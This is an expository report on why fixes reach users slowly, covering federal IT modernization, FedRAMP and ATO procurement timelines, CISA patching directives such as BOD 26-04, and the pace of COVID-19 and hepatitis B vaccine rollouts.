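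For heart implants, the risk of updating is closer to the risk of waiting. Abbott reported complications in 0.032% of its updates, or about 130 of 406,000. Most were brief discomfort, but about 16 patients needed further surgery. At that rate, an update has to prevent more than about one comparable injury per 25,000 patients to be worth the surgical risk. Menon found 18 FDA security alerts from 2013 to January 2025 and no reported injuries or deaths from the flaws. Some patients who waited may have been better off, because Abbott expected new software for the doctors' programming equipment to cut the rate of extra surgery by about half.

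The absence of reported injuries is weaker evidence than it seems, since many devices can't detect an attack, according to the FDA. The argument about implants also doesn't extend to equipment on a hospital network. An attacker usually has to get near an implant, but ransomware can disable networked equipment from another country, as WannaCry did to NHS scanners.

Isolation is less dependable than its defenders often assume. In January 2003, the Slammer worm entered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and it shut down a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already offline, and operators still had analog backup instruments that the worm could not affect. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. They could have patched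 the infected computers without changing the reactor's protection system, so the safety argument for delaying updates hardly applied to those computers.

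## Government computer systems: replacement, purchasing and security authorization

Government offices often know for years that a system is unsafe, unlike the engineers at Davis-Besse, who left a flaw open because they had not heard of the patch. Before replacing the system or buying something to protect it, an office needs money from the legislature, a contract with a supplier, and a signed statement from an official that the new system is secure enough.

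### Ten old systems, six years later

In June 2019 the congressional auditor GAO named the ten federal computer systems most in need of modernization. All were legacy systems, meaning they were still in use but were hard to change or no longer supported by their makers. According to GAO's *Information Technology*, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten by February 2025.

| Agency | System's age in 2019 (years) | Status in February 2025 |
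|---|---|---|
| Defense | 14 | Finished in fiscal 2020 |
| Small Business Administration | 17 | Finished in April 2023 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 34 | Finished in September 2024 |
| Education | 46 | Due September 2025 |
| Transportation | 35 | Due 2026 |
| Interior | 18 | Due August 2027 |
| Social Security Administration | 45 | At least two more years |
| Treasury | 51 | Due 2028 |
| Health and Human Services | 50 | Due at the end of fiscal 2035 |
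| Homeland Security | 8 to 11 | No date |

In 2019, eight of the ten systems had no complete modernization plan, and GAO did not report until April 2024 that all eight agencies had written one. GAO had picked the ten as the most critical from a list of 65. Agencies finished modernizing 25 of the other 55 (45%) and three of the ten (30%). The systems that most need replacing may well be the hardest to replace, though ten systems are too few to prove much.

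A system's age alone is a poor guide to its risk. One Treasury tax system is 59 years old but runs on year-old hardware that its maker still supports. It is more worrying that seven of the 11 systems GAO listed as most critical in 2025 have known vulnerabilities that agencies can fix only by modernizing the whole system, not by patching it.

Replacement can also go wrong. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) abandoned three attempts to modernize its health records before starting a fourth in 2017. It paused that one in 2023, after five medical centers had switched, because clinicians and veterans were unhappy with the new system. VA's inspector general had already linked harm in 149 patients to a fault that sent doctors' orders to a queue nobody was watching. GAO reports that by August 2026 VA had not fully carried out 14 of GAO's 18 recommendations for the project.

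UK departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and the government does not know how vulnerable they are to attack, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* reports that 28% of them, or about 64, were rated red for risk. Independent assessors examined 58 critical systems in 2024 and found significant gaps, some in basics such as knowing what equipment a department has.

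The National Audit Office calls the skills shortage the biggest risk, since one in three government security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. The government had promised to harden its critical functions by 2025, but *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns* (Trendall, 2025) reports that it will miss that target.

### From a request to a signed contract

A US agency that needs new money for a project has to start about two years ahead. If an office decides in late 2026 that it wants a new security tool, it has already missed the budget for fiscal 2028, because agencies sent those requests to the White House in September 2026. The next chance is fiscal 2029:

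1. In spring 2027 the office makes its case inside the agency.
2. In September 2027 the agency sends its request to the White House budget office.
3. In February 2028 the president sends a budget to Congress.
4. On October 1, 2028, the fiscal year begins and the agency can spend the money, if Congress has passed the spending law.
5. A contracting officer finds out who sells such tools and publishes a notice. For large purchases, the law normally requires 15 days between the notice and the request for bids, then 30 days for companies to answer. Commercial products can move faster.
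6. The agency compares the bids and signs a contract. No general deadline applies. When GAO examined 129 weapons contracts in 2018, the time from the request for bids to the award ranged from less than a month to more than four years.
7. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide. The agency normally has to hold off on the work until then.

Congress passed all its regular spending bills on time in only four of the fifty fiscal years from 1977 to 2026. When the bills are late, agencies run on temporary funding, which they generally can't spend on new projects.

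An agency can avoid most of this wait if it has money left in its current budget and the product is on a government-wide contract. These contracts, many of them negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), already set the basic terms with the vendor, so the agency only has to place an order.

Congress also created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to pay for modernization outside the yearly budget cycle. According to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. The 24 largest agencies planned to spend about $83 billion on running existing systems in fiscal 2025 alone.

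### The authorization to operate

A federal agency also needs an authorization to operate (ATO), an official's formal decision that a system is secure enough to be used. The agency's security team first judges how much harm would follow if the system's data leaked, changed or became unavailable. That judgment determines which controls, such as login rules, activity logs and backups, the system needs from a standard catalog.

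The team writes a security plan that explains how the system meets each control. Assessors then test the controls and report what they found, and the team lists the remaining weaknesses with a date for fixing each one. Finally, a senior official reads the file and signs it to accept the remaining risk on the agency's behalf.

An authorization to operate (ATO) can take weeks for a simple system whose vendor already has good evidence of its security, and a year or more for a complicated one. Each ATO covers one system at one agency. A second agency tends to run its own tests on the same product because it may store more sensitive data in it or connect it to different networks, and because its own official will have to answer for a breach.

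Agencies repeat much of that work. Suppose 20 agencies buy the same cloud product and each spends 500 hours on its ATO, 400 assessing the vendor's side and 100 assessing its own setup. Together they spend 10,000 hours. If they shared a single assessment of the vendor, they would spend 400 + 20 × 100 = 2,400 hours.

### FedRAMP and the 20x reform

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by GSA, provides that shared assessment for cloud services. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) describes the traditional route, called Rev5. A provider wrote a package of hundreds or thousands of pages, hired an outside assessor, and found an agency willing to sponsor it by granting the first ATO. FedRAMP started its own review only after these steps.

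That last review used to take more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025). By the end of September 2025, the average was under 30 days. GSA (2025) credited 20x, a redesign of the process announced in March 2025. But when GSA made that claim in August, only four services had passed through the 20x pilot, while FedRAMP had granted 114 authorizations in that fiscal year.

Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, gave a simpler explanation in Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026). In late 2024 the program had more than 80 staff, but fewer than 20 worked on assessments. He moved almost everyone onto them, and the backlog was gone in six months. The improvement lasted through deep staff cuts, which had reduced the workforce to 28 by September 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New 'FedRAMP Cybersecurity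 Service' for 2026*. Most of the old delay was therefore probably time spent in a queue waiting for assessment.

FedRAMP (2025) counts the 30 days from submission, so the figure excludes time spent on the paperwork, the outside assessment and the search for a sponsor. GSA designed 20x to shorten those steps. Under 20x, a provider no longer needs a sponsor, and it shows that it meets a set of security indicators by using evidence that software can keep up to date.

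There is little evidence on how much time is saved before submission. RegScale got its authorization six months after starting its audit, compared with a traditional 18 to 24 months, according to ExecutiveBiz's *RegScale CISO Discusses FedRAMP 20x*. But RegScale sells compliance software, so it was likely better prepared than most companies. FedRAMP granted the first authorizations 108 days after the pilot for mid-level services opened, but they went to three providers that had already passed an earlier pilot.

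For the AI search company Perplexity, the wait was either two months or eleven, depending on when the count starts:

- By November 19, 2025, FedRAMP had accepted it for faster treatment as an AI service, according to Nazzaro (2025), in *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*.
- On February 1, 2026, it became certified for low-risk uses, as FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* shows.
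- On August 31, FedRAMP began accepting applications for full Class C certification, the new name for the middle level (FedRAMP (2026) gives the schedule).
- On October 29, Perplexity received that certification, according to the compliance company Secureframe.

Perplexity was the first product to get full Class C certification under FedRAMP 20x, 19 months after GSA announced the reform. By early November, seven products had the entry-level Class A and nearly 100 were in process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Class A accepts an existing commercial audit in place of a new one, but auditors usually observe a company for several months before they issue the audit report. Class D, for the most sensitive data, should open in early 2027.

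After FedRAMP certifies a product, each agency must still sign its own authorization letter before using it. In May 2026, most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package, according to FedTech. If FedRAMP certifies many more products through 20x, the queue may move from FedRAMP to the agencies.

### One agency, two timelines

Suppose an agency decides on December 1, 2026, that it wants a cloud-based AI tool to search its software for flaws and suggest fixes, and a developer is willing to sell it one. In the fast case, the agency has money, the tool is on an existing contract, and the developer already has FedRAMP certification. In the slow case, none of this is true, and the agency takes almost every step one after another. The numbers are months from the agency's decision.

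| Step | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the need | 0–1 (assumed) | 0–3 (assumed), in parallel with the budget request |
| Get the money | No wait | 0–25: until October 2028 by the official calendar, plus 3 months because Congress is late (assumed) |
| Sign a contract | 1–3 (assumed) | 25–34 (assumed) |
| Resolve a protest | None | 34–37 (the 100-day limit) |
| Get FedRAMP certification | No wait | 37–43 (assumed to match RegScale's six months) |
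| Get the agency's ATO | 1–3 (assumed), in parallel with the contract | 43–49 (assumed) |
| Install | 3–4 (assumed) | 49–52 (assumed) |
| Tool in use | April 2027 | April 2031 |

The agency on the slow path could save 18 months without weakening any control if it asked for bids before the money arrived, with the contract contingent on funding, and the vendor sought certification at the same time. VA has already told vendors that they don't need FedRAMP certification to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). The tool would then be in use after 34 months, including 25 spent waiting for money. FedRAMP's old year-long queue would not have changed that date, because the vendor could have waited in it while the agency waited for funding.

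On the slow path, the vendor will probably have replaced the AI model several times before the agency starts using the tool. Unless the authorization to operate (ATO) allows for changes to the product, the agency will need new approval for each one. If the tool finds a flaw in a system like the seven on GAO's list, the agency will have to submit another budget request to modernize that system.

### What the controls prevent

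Congress controls spending so that officials can't commit public money on their own. Public notices and open bidding stop officials from steering contracts to friends, and protests let losing bidders challenge bad decisions. In recent years, about half of the protests to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) have brought the bidder some relief, often because the agency agreed to correct a mistake before GAO ruled.

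Hurried buying has caused clear losses. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, the US emergency agency FEMA gave a one-person company a $156 million contract for 30 million meals, then canceled it after only 50,000 had arrived. In 2020 the UK government bought surgical gowns from PPE Medpro through a fast lane for suppliers referred by politicians or officials. In 2025 the High Court ordered the company to repay about £122 million because it had not shown that the gowns were sterile. These were emergency purchases of physical goods, so they are a better argument for checking a supplier's ability to deliver than for a two-year budget cycle.

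The security benefit of requiring authorization is harder to judge. In 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management found 11 of its 47 major systems running without a valid authorization to operate. The following year the office discovered that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. The intruders used a contractor's stolen login, which multi-factor authentication could have made much less useful. The missing authorizations did not let them in, but a proper assessment might have pushed the office to add multi-factor authentication sooner.

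A valid authorization doesn't guarantee good upkeep either. In 2025, FedRAMP's messages about an emergency directive didn't reach certified providers because the providers had neglected their inboxes (FedRAMP 2026). FedRAMP now tests whether providers respond. From December 7, 2026, providers must also follow new rules on handling vulnerabilities, according to Mondaq's *Time For A Change*.

FedRAMP cleared its backlog without removing a security check, so there is little reason to expect harm from that change. 20x is riskier because it changes the check itself. Under 20x, providers largely choose and justify their own security methods, whereas Rev5 prescribed which controls to use. The first full Class C certification is only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether the new check misses weaknesses that the old one would have caught.

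## Federal patching deadlines and other mandates

A federal system still needs patches after an official authorizes it, and since 2015 US civilian agencies have had binding deadlines for installing them. Agencies patched much faster under those deadlines, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement the deadlines caused, because regular scans, a huge data breach and pressure from the White House also pushed agencies to patch faster.

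### What a directive can compel

A binding operational directive (BOD) is a security order that US federal civilian agencies must follow. In 2014, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the power to issue these orders, which it now does through CISA. An order also covers systems that an outside company runs for an agency. It doesn't cover national security systems, certain military and intelligence systems, state and local governments, or private companies.

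CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the November 2021 order that created the KEV catalog, gave agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its CVE ID was assigned before 2021. An agency that couldn't patch a machine in time had to isolate it or take it off the network. CISA granted no waivers, but an agency having trouble complying could ask to discuss other protections and a realistic date.

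Agencies that miss a deadline face mild consequences. TechTarget's *DHS patching directive brings shorter deadlines* (2019) reports that under a 2019 order, a late agency had three working days to send CISA a repair plan. BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but set no penalty for lateness, according to SecurityWeek. CISA can't fine an agency or dismiss its staff, but it sends a yearly status report to the White House budget office, so a late agency may have to explain the delay to the people who review its budget.

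### What happened after each order

| Order | What agencies had to do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01 (May 2015) | Fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 30 days | Average time fell from 149 days to 20 |
| BOD 16-02 (September 2016) | Secure or replace certain network devices within 45 days | Half the agencies finished within six months, the rest within two years |
| BOD 18-01 (October 2017) | Encrypt public websites within 120 days and block forged email within a year | Domains with an email policy rose from about 18% to 85% in a year |
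| BOD 19-02 (April 2019) | Fix critical internet-facing flaws within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30 | Average for closed flaws fell below both limits |
| BOD 22-01 (November 2021) | Fix KEV flaws, usually within two weeks | Share open for 45 days or more fell by about 70% by 2023 |

The most impressive result is the drop in agencies' patching time from 149 days to 20. FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149* quotes Chris Krebs, then CISA's director, for those figures. A GAO count, reported by ExecutiveGov, is less flattering. Agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws within the 30-day deadline and missed it for the rest, roughly three in ten. Both results can be true if most repairs were quick and the late ones took much longer, or if the average left out flaws that were still open.

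The early result for BOD 19-02 left out flaws that were slow to fix. In FedTech (2019), a CISA official described the average time to fix "closed vulnerabilities" only a few months after CISA had told agencies about the new limits. A newly found flaw that would take six months to fix could not yet appear in that average.

Agencies carried out the network device order much more slowly because patching wasn't always enough. Smart Cities Dive reports that they had trouble changing default settings and replacing devices that manufacturers no longer supported. A 45-day deadline does little to speed up compliance when an agency has to buy new equipment first.

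BOD 18-01 has the most trustworthy measurements, because anyone can look up a domain's email policy, called DMARC. The policy asks receiving mail servers to deliver, treat as suspicious, or reject messages that claim to come from the domain but fail a check of their sender. The email-security company Agari found that about 85% of the covered domains had a policy at the one-year deadline and about three-quarters asked for rejection, as the order required. Some of this was easy, since a domain that sends no email can reject everything. The order probably did less to increase web encryption, because the White House had already told agencies in 2015 to encrypt their public sites by the end of 2016.

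CISA said in 2023 that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) under BOD 22-01. That total means little without the number still open, so the drop in instances left open for a long time is better evidence.

### Did the deadlines cause the improvement?

Unlike the Heartbleed researchers' emails, these orders were not assigned at random, so the evidence about them has to come from less fair comparisons.

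The 149 days ran from when an agency heard about a flaw, so agencies were slow before 2015 even with warnings, and warnings alone can't explain why they later sped up. But within weeks of BOD 15-01, the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen its records, and the White House ordered a 30-day "sprint" to fix critical flaws and expand the use of multi-factor authentication. Agencies would probably have patched faster that summer even without BOD 15-01.

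Bitsight reported in 2024 that organizations overall fixed only about 40% of KEV cases by CISA's deadline. Federal agencies were 56% more likely than others to meet the deadline, which would put their rate at about 62% if the rate for others was 40%.

Some of that gap may be due to selection, since federal agencies are large and have security staff, while the comparison group includes many small firms. Agencies also get weekly scan reports from CISA and a shared dashboard that highlights KEV flaws. In the Heartbleed experiment, sending operators a list of their vulnerable machines raised the share who started patching by 47%, even though they had no legal obligation to patch. An order that comes with such a list would probably increase patching somewhat even if everyone ignored the deadline.

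The catalog also seems to help organizations that don't have to follow it. Bitsight found that the median time to fix a flaw was 174 days for KEV flaws and 621 days for others, and most of the organizations in its data were under no federal order. Those organizations may have reacted to CISA's list or to the attacks that put the flaws on it. CISA found a smaller difference within federal agencies, which fixed KEV flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws.

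The comparisons suggest that deadlines shorten the lag, but by less than the fall from 149 days to 20 implies. The deadlines work together with the scans, which identify what an agency needs to fix and let CISA see some of what it hasn't fixed.

### BOD 26-04: four questions and five deadlines

On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced the 2019 and 2021 orders with CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). The agency said that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and the first attacks. The new order sets each deadline by four questions:

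- Is the machine reachable from a public network by people the agency doesn't trust?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the last three answers for every numbered flaw. The agency has to answer the first one itself, machine by machine.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, gives all 16 combinations. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that someone has already broken in.

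| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

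The three-day limit applies whenever at least three of the four answers point to danger. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports this rule correctly. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) wrongly applies the limit to every KEV flaw that gives attackers total control. Such a flaw gets 14 days if the machine is not exposed and attackers can't automate the attack.

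Suppose a flaw outside the catalog lets an automated attack take over a server completely. An agency has three days to fix it on a public website and 60 days on an internal server. If CISA then adds the flaw to the catalog, the agency has three days to fix the internal server too, and must also check it for intruders. An agency may get more time to patch a machine if it takes the machine off the public internet, which gives it a reason to do so before the patch is ready.

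The limits are in calendar days. According to ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), the count starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it, whichever comes first. An agency therefore can't gain time by scanning less often. CISA listed a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft business software on Friday, June 12, with a due date of Monday, June 15, so a team that didn't work weekends would have had to do all the work on Monday.

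### Is three days realistic?

CISA argues that agencies can fix a few flaws very quickly if they postpone many others. At one large agency it studied, 1% of the flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

Even 1% can be a lot of work. An agency with 200,000 open cases would have 2,000 in the three-day group, though one patch might close hundreds of them. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, wrote on LinkedIn that he expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and remains "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them, according to CyberScoop. runZero counted 31 catalog entries with three-day deadlines on the day of the order, and four of the next five entries also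 got three days. These counts are consistent with CISA's 1%, because most flaws on an agency's machines never enter the catalog, and those that do are unusually dangerous. According to Tenable, 83% of actively exploited flaws give attackers total control.

The share of flaws that can wait may fall below 60%. In CISA's table, a flaw can wait for the next upgrade only if attackers can't automate the attack. If AI makes more attacks automatable, some of those flaws will move to the 60-day group, and the agency will lose part of the time it had saved for urgent repairs.

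The order requires a check for intrusions as well as fast patching. According to The Record, CISA stressed that "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor". For example, many servers hit in the 2021 Exchange attacks still had back doors after their owners patched them. CISA's guidance, which Inside Privacy summarizes, recommends saving evidence from a machine's memory before patching, because the evidence disappears when the machine loses power. Staff should install critical patches within 24 hours of the KEV listing and finish a report on any intrusion within 72. IANS's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that the order is vague about what the check must include. IANS expects it to mean searching logs for known traces of an attack.

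Agencies have to meet the new deadlines from December 7, 2026, so nobody can measure compliance yet.

### Mandates that cut off access

Cloud providers that sell to the government face a much harsher penalty than the agencies do. Starting on the same date, December 7, FedRAMP (2026) will require every certified provider to follow new rules designed to meet or exceed BOD 26-04. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification until March 7, 2027, under a correction plan that all agencies will hear about, but after that FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

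FedRAMP originally planned to make these rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. BOD 26-04 made the start date almost six months earlier and the final date about ten months earlier. Most older FedRAMP services still scan only once a month, which is too infrequent for a three-day deadline because a flaw that appears the day after a scan would go unseen for weeks. Under the new rules, providers should assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise, but they can sometimes block the route to a flaw instead of fully fixing it.

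Google and Yahoo made a similar threat to bulk email senders in October 2023, when they announced that these senders would have to prove which domain their messages came from and publish a DMARC policy. Google applied the rules to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. The rules took effect in February 2024. Google first returned temporary errors for some failing messages, then began rejecting a growing share of failing messages in April.

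Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024. EasyDMARC, which sells tools for managing DMARC policies, found that the share of 1.8 million leading email domains with such a policy rose from about 27% in 2023 to 48% in 2025. DMARC had been available since 2012, so reaching 27% had taken more than a decade of voluntary adoption. Both companies have an interest in these results, but outsiders can check the domain counts, and the timing of the increase is consistent with an effect from the mandate.

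If a company ignored the rules, its invoices or advertisements soon bounced, so it had a reason to comply even if it didn't consider forged email a serious threat. Google didn't have to inspect companies because Gmail's servers already checked every message. CISA has no comparable way to make an agency's systems stop working when it misses a deadline.

The email rules were weaker than BOD 18-01, however. Google and Yahoo let senders ask receivers to deliver suspicious mail and report it, while DHS required agencies to have it rejected outright. More than half of the policies in EasyDMARC's 2025 count were still the weaker kind. Those senders satisfied the mandate without asking receivers to take any action against criminals forging their addresses.

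### How mandates go wrong

Government orders can also lead to compliance that exists only on paper. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) found that the directives were often effective, but that agencies often finished late and DHS did not consistently make sure they had fully complied. DHS had no strategy for checking agencies' reports. CISA's external scans can catch a false report about a public web server, but they miss flaws visible only from inside the network.

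BOD 26-04 creates another way for this problem to arise, because each agency decides for itself whether a machine is publicly exposed. For a KEV flaw that gives total control but isn't automatable, the deadline is three days if the machine is exposed and 14 if it isn't. Beardsley expects disputes over unclear cases, such as a machine behind a firewall that was itself just found to have a flaw. Many organizations lack a complete list of their equipment, so an honest mistake is at least as likely as a dishonest answer.

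A deadline can also pull staff away from more dangerous flaws. BOD 22-01 gave agencies the same two weeks to fix a KEV flaw on an isolated test machine as one on a public login page. The new table reduces that problem and puts some flaws that nobody has exploited yet ahead of KEV flaws on internal machines. But very short deadlines leave less time to test patches. In runZero's *From two weeks to three days*, Beardsley warns that if too many entries get three days, agencies will no longer be able to tell from the catalog what is urgent.

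CISA lists a flaw in the KEV catalog only if there is a clear remedy, so the catalog leaves out flaws that attackers are exploiting but defenders have no way to fix. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that BOD 26-04 doesn't address that situation and calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic". Attackers were using the PeopleSoft flaw before Oracle released its fix on June 10, so an agency that met the June 15 deadline could still have had an intruder inside, which only the check would reveal.

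Old systems are a harder case. CISA tells agencies to isolate or disconnect machines they can't patch, but the Treasury can't just switch off a system that processes taxes. Most of the critical legacy systems on GAO's 2025 list have flaws that no patch can remove, and a deadline in days doesn't provide the money to replace those systems. Flaws in the lowest-risk group can wait until the "next upgrade," which could be a long time away, perhaps 2035 for the old system at Health and Human Services.

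These orders don't cover most of the organizations that adopt protections late. CISA encourages states, cities and operators of critical infrastructure to follow the same schedule, and anyone can use the KEV catalog for free. Contractors may have to follow the schedule if agencies write it into their contracts. A small water utility can use the catalog but has no deadline to meet, and it often has no one on staff to install the patches. If the utility signs up, CISA will scan its internet-facing systems for free, but the utility still has to do the repairs.

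## Vaccines: from a working design to vaccinated people

A federal agency with three days to install a patch can at least download it immediately, because copying software costs almost nothing. For a vaccine, a factory has to make every dose, someone has to keep it cold on the way to a clinic, and a nurse has to inject it into someone who consents. In 2020, scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine in three days. Almost four years later, most people in the poorest countries had not received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

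### One COVID-19 vaccine, stage by stage

Moderna's vaccine, mRNA-1273, contains mRNA, genetic instructions that the body's cells use to build the spike protein found on the coronavirus's surface. The immune system can then respond faster to the virus itself. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health needed only the virus's genetic sequence to design the vaccine, and scientists in China published that sequence on January 10, 2020.

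The table shows how much of two periods each stage took up. The first period ends when half of Americans were fully vaccinated, and the second ends in late November 2023, when low-income countries had still not reached that level.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share, United States | Share, low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Jan 10–13, 2020 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| First batch and trial preparation | Jan 13–Mar 16 | 63 | 11% | 4% |
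| Early trials | Mar 16–Jul 27 | 133 | 23% | 9% |
| Main trial, until Moderna applied for authorization | Jul 27–Nov 30 | 126 | 22% | 9% |
| FDA review | Nov 30–Dec 18 | 18 | 3% | 1% |
| Wait for first doses | Dec 18–21 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Vaccinating half the population | Dec 21, 2020–Aug 6, 2021 (US) | 228 (US) | 40% | At least 76% |

The trial dates come from *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* and *SARS-CoV-2*. The last row counts people vaccinated with any COVID-19 vaccine, since Moderna's was one of several. By September 22, 2021, the US share had reached only 54%, according to Fortune (2021). In low-income countries, 29% of people had two doses by November 2023, as a data brief from Gavi (2023) shows. (Gavi is an alliance that pools money from donors and helps poorer countries buy vaccines.)

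Developing a vaccine and showing that it worked took almost 11 months, and approval took 18 days. Nearly all of the remaining time went into making doses and getting them to people.

### What made it faster

Moderna overlapped its trials, whereas a company normally finishes one trial, studies the results and then raises money for the next. Phase 1, which tests safety and dose in a small group, began on March 16. Phase 2 began on May 29 with 600 volunteers, and phase 3 began on July 27 with about 30,000, while researchers were still following the earlier volunteers.

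The US government paid for the planning and running of phases 2 and 3 of Moderna's vaccine trials, according to *Super-rapid race for saving lives by developing COVID-19 vaccines*. In August 2020 it also agreed to buy 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so Moderna could manufacture doses during the trial. If the government had risked the whole $1.5 billion on a vaccine with a 50% chance of failing, its expected loss would have been $750 million, far less than the cost of a few more months of the pandemic.

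The three-day design depended on years of earlier work. Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had already found how to hold the spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which produces better antibodies. Moderna had also spent years developing mRNA vaccines. *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19* reports that the company delivered its first vaccine for testing in about six weeks.

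High infection rates also shortened the trials. A phase 3 trial gives half the volunteers a placebo and waits until enough people fall ill to compare the groups. Moderna's main analysis included 196 cases, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 1 − 11/185 = 94% of cases. At a tenth of the infection rate, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long or ten times as many volunteers.

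### What stayed slow

Moderna expected to have about 20 million doses ready for the United States by the end of 2020, enough for 10 million people. Authorizing the vaccine in the summer would therefore have protected few people at first.

Rich countries bought doses in advance, which sped up development but left later buyers waiting. By August 2021, about half of people in high-income countries were vaccinated, compared with just over 1% in low-income countries, according to the World Economic Forum (2021). COVAX, the international program for sharing vaccines, relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and India restricted exports in March 2021. ONE Data describes supply as the main constraint on vaccination in Africa until early 2022.

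Vaccination coverage in Africa stayed low even after supply improved. *COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage* reports that the share of people in the World Health Organization's (WHO's) African region who had completed the first course was 7% in 2021, 26% in 2022 and 32% in 2023. Many people had already had COVID-19 by then, so they had less reason to seek a vaccine. The share with at least one dose ranged from 0.3% to 89% between countries, and it exceeded 70% in Liberia and Rwanda, which are both low-income, so poverty alone doesn't explain the low coverage. People's willingness to be vaccinated also limited the US campaign, in which daily vaccinations peaked in April 2021 and then fell, although pharmacies had plenty of doses.

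Group averages can hide low coverage in the slowest countries. When COVAX closed, Gavi (2023) announced that two-dose coverage in a group of 92 lower-income economies had reached 57%. Without India, coverage in the group was 49%, and in low-income countries alone it was the 29% given above.

### Hepatitis B: two decades before most poor countries started

COVID-19 vaccination was still much faster than an ordinary rollout. Regulators first approved a hepatitis B vaccine in 1982. *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries* (Brooks, Smith and colleagues, 2012) found that no low-income country was using it in its national program five years later, 3% were after ten years, and 10% were after 15 years. On average, low-income countries started after 21.2 years and high-income countries after 13.3.

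The WHO did not recommend the hepatitis B vaccine for every country until 1992. A version combined with other childhood vaccines, which avoided separate injections, followed in 1996, and large-scale international funding began only in 2000, when Gavi was founded. Vaccination was also easy to postpone, because an infected baby may not develop liver cancer until decades later, so a health minister who paid for it in 1985 would have seen little benefit while in office.

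The 21.2 years run only to the start of a program, when most children may still be unvaccinated. *Assessing vaccine introduction and uptake timelines in Gavi-supported countries* (Luthra, Jin and colleagues, 2021) tracked the pentavalent vaccine, which protects against hepatitis B and four other diseases, in 69 countries. By 2016, all 69 were giving it to nearly as many children as received the long-established vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. That was 34 years after the first approval of a hepatitis B vaccine. Some countries had used other hepatitis B vaccines earlier, so 34 years is a rough upper estimate of the time from approval to wide use.

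### How Gavi changed the interval

The share of low-income countries using hepatitis B vaccine rose sharply once Gavi's funding began. Luthra and colleagues measured how quickly later vaccines reached their first Gavi-supported country:

| Vaccine | Licensing to first country | Licensing to wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Pentavalent | About 5 years | 20.5 years to full target |
| Pneumococcal, from the first version | About 11 years | 16.9 years to half of target |
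| Pneumococcal, later versions only | About 2 years | 8.1 years to half of target |
| Meningitis A, in mass campaigns | 0.6 years | |

The target is the coverage each country already achieves with its established childhood vaccine, so a country with weak clinics has a low target.

The median time to the first country was 5.4 years. The fairer comparison for hepatitis B is the eight years it took the first low-income country to start using the vaccine. The 21.2-year figure for hepatitis B is an average across countries, so comparing it with 5.4 years would exaggerate Gavi's effect.

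The fastest vaccines had a WHO recommendation or a Gavi funding decision before they were licensed, or WHO quality approval soon afterwards. Organizations saved time by overlapping steps, as Moderna did with its trials. Donors also promised in advance to buy pneumococcal vaccine. *Accelerating Typhoid Conjugate Vaccine Introduction* credits those promises with securing factory capacity, though shortages still delayed many countries.

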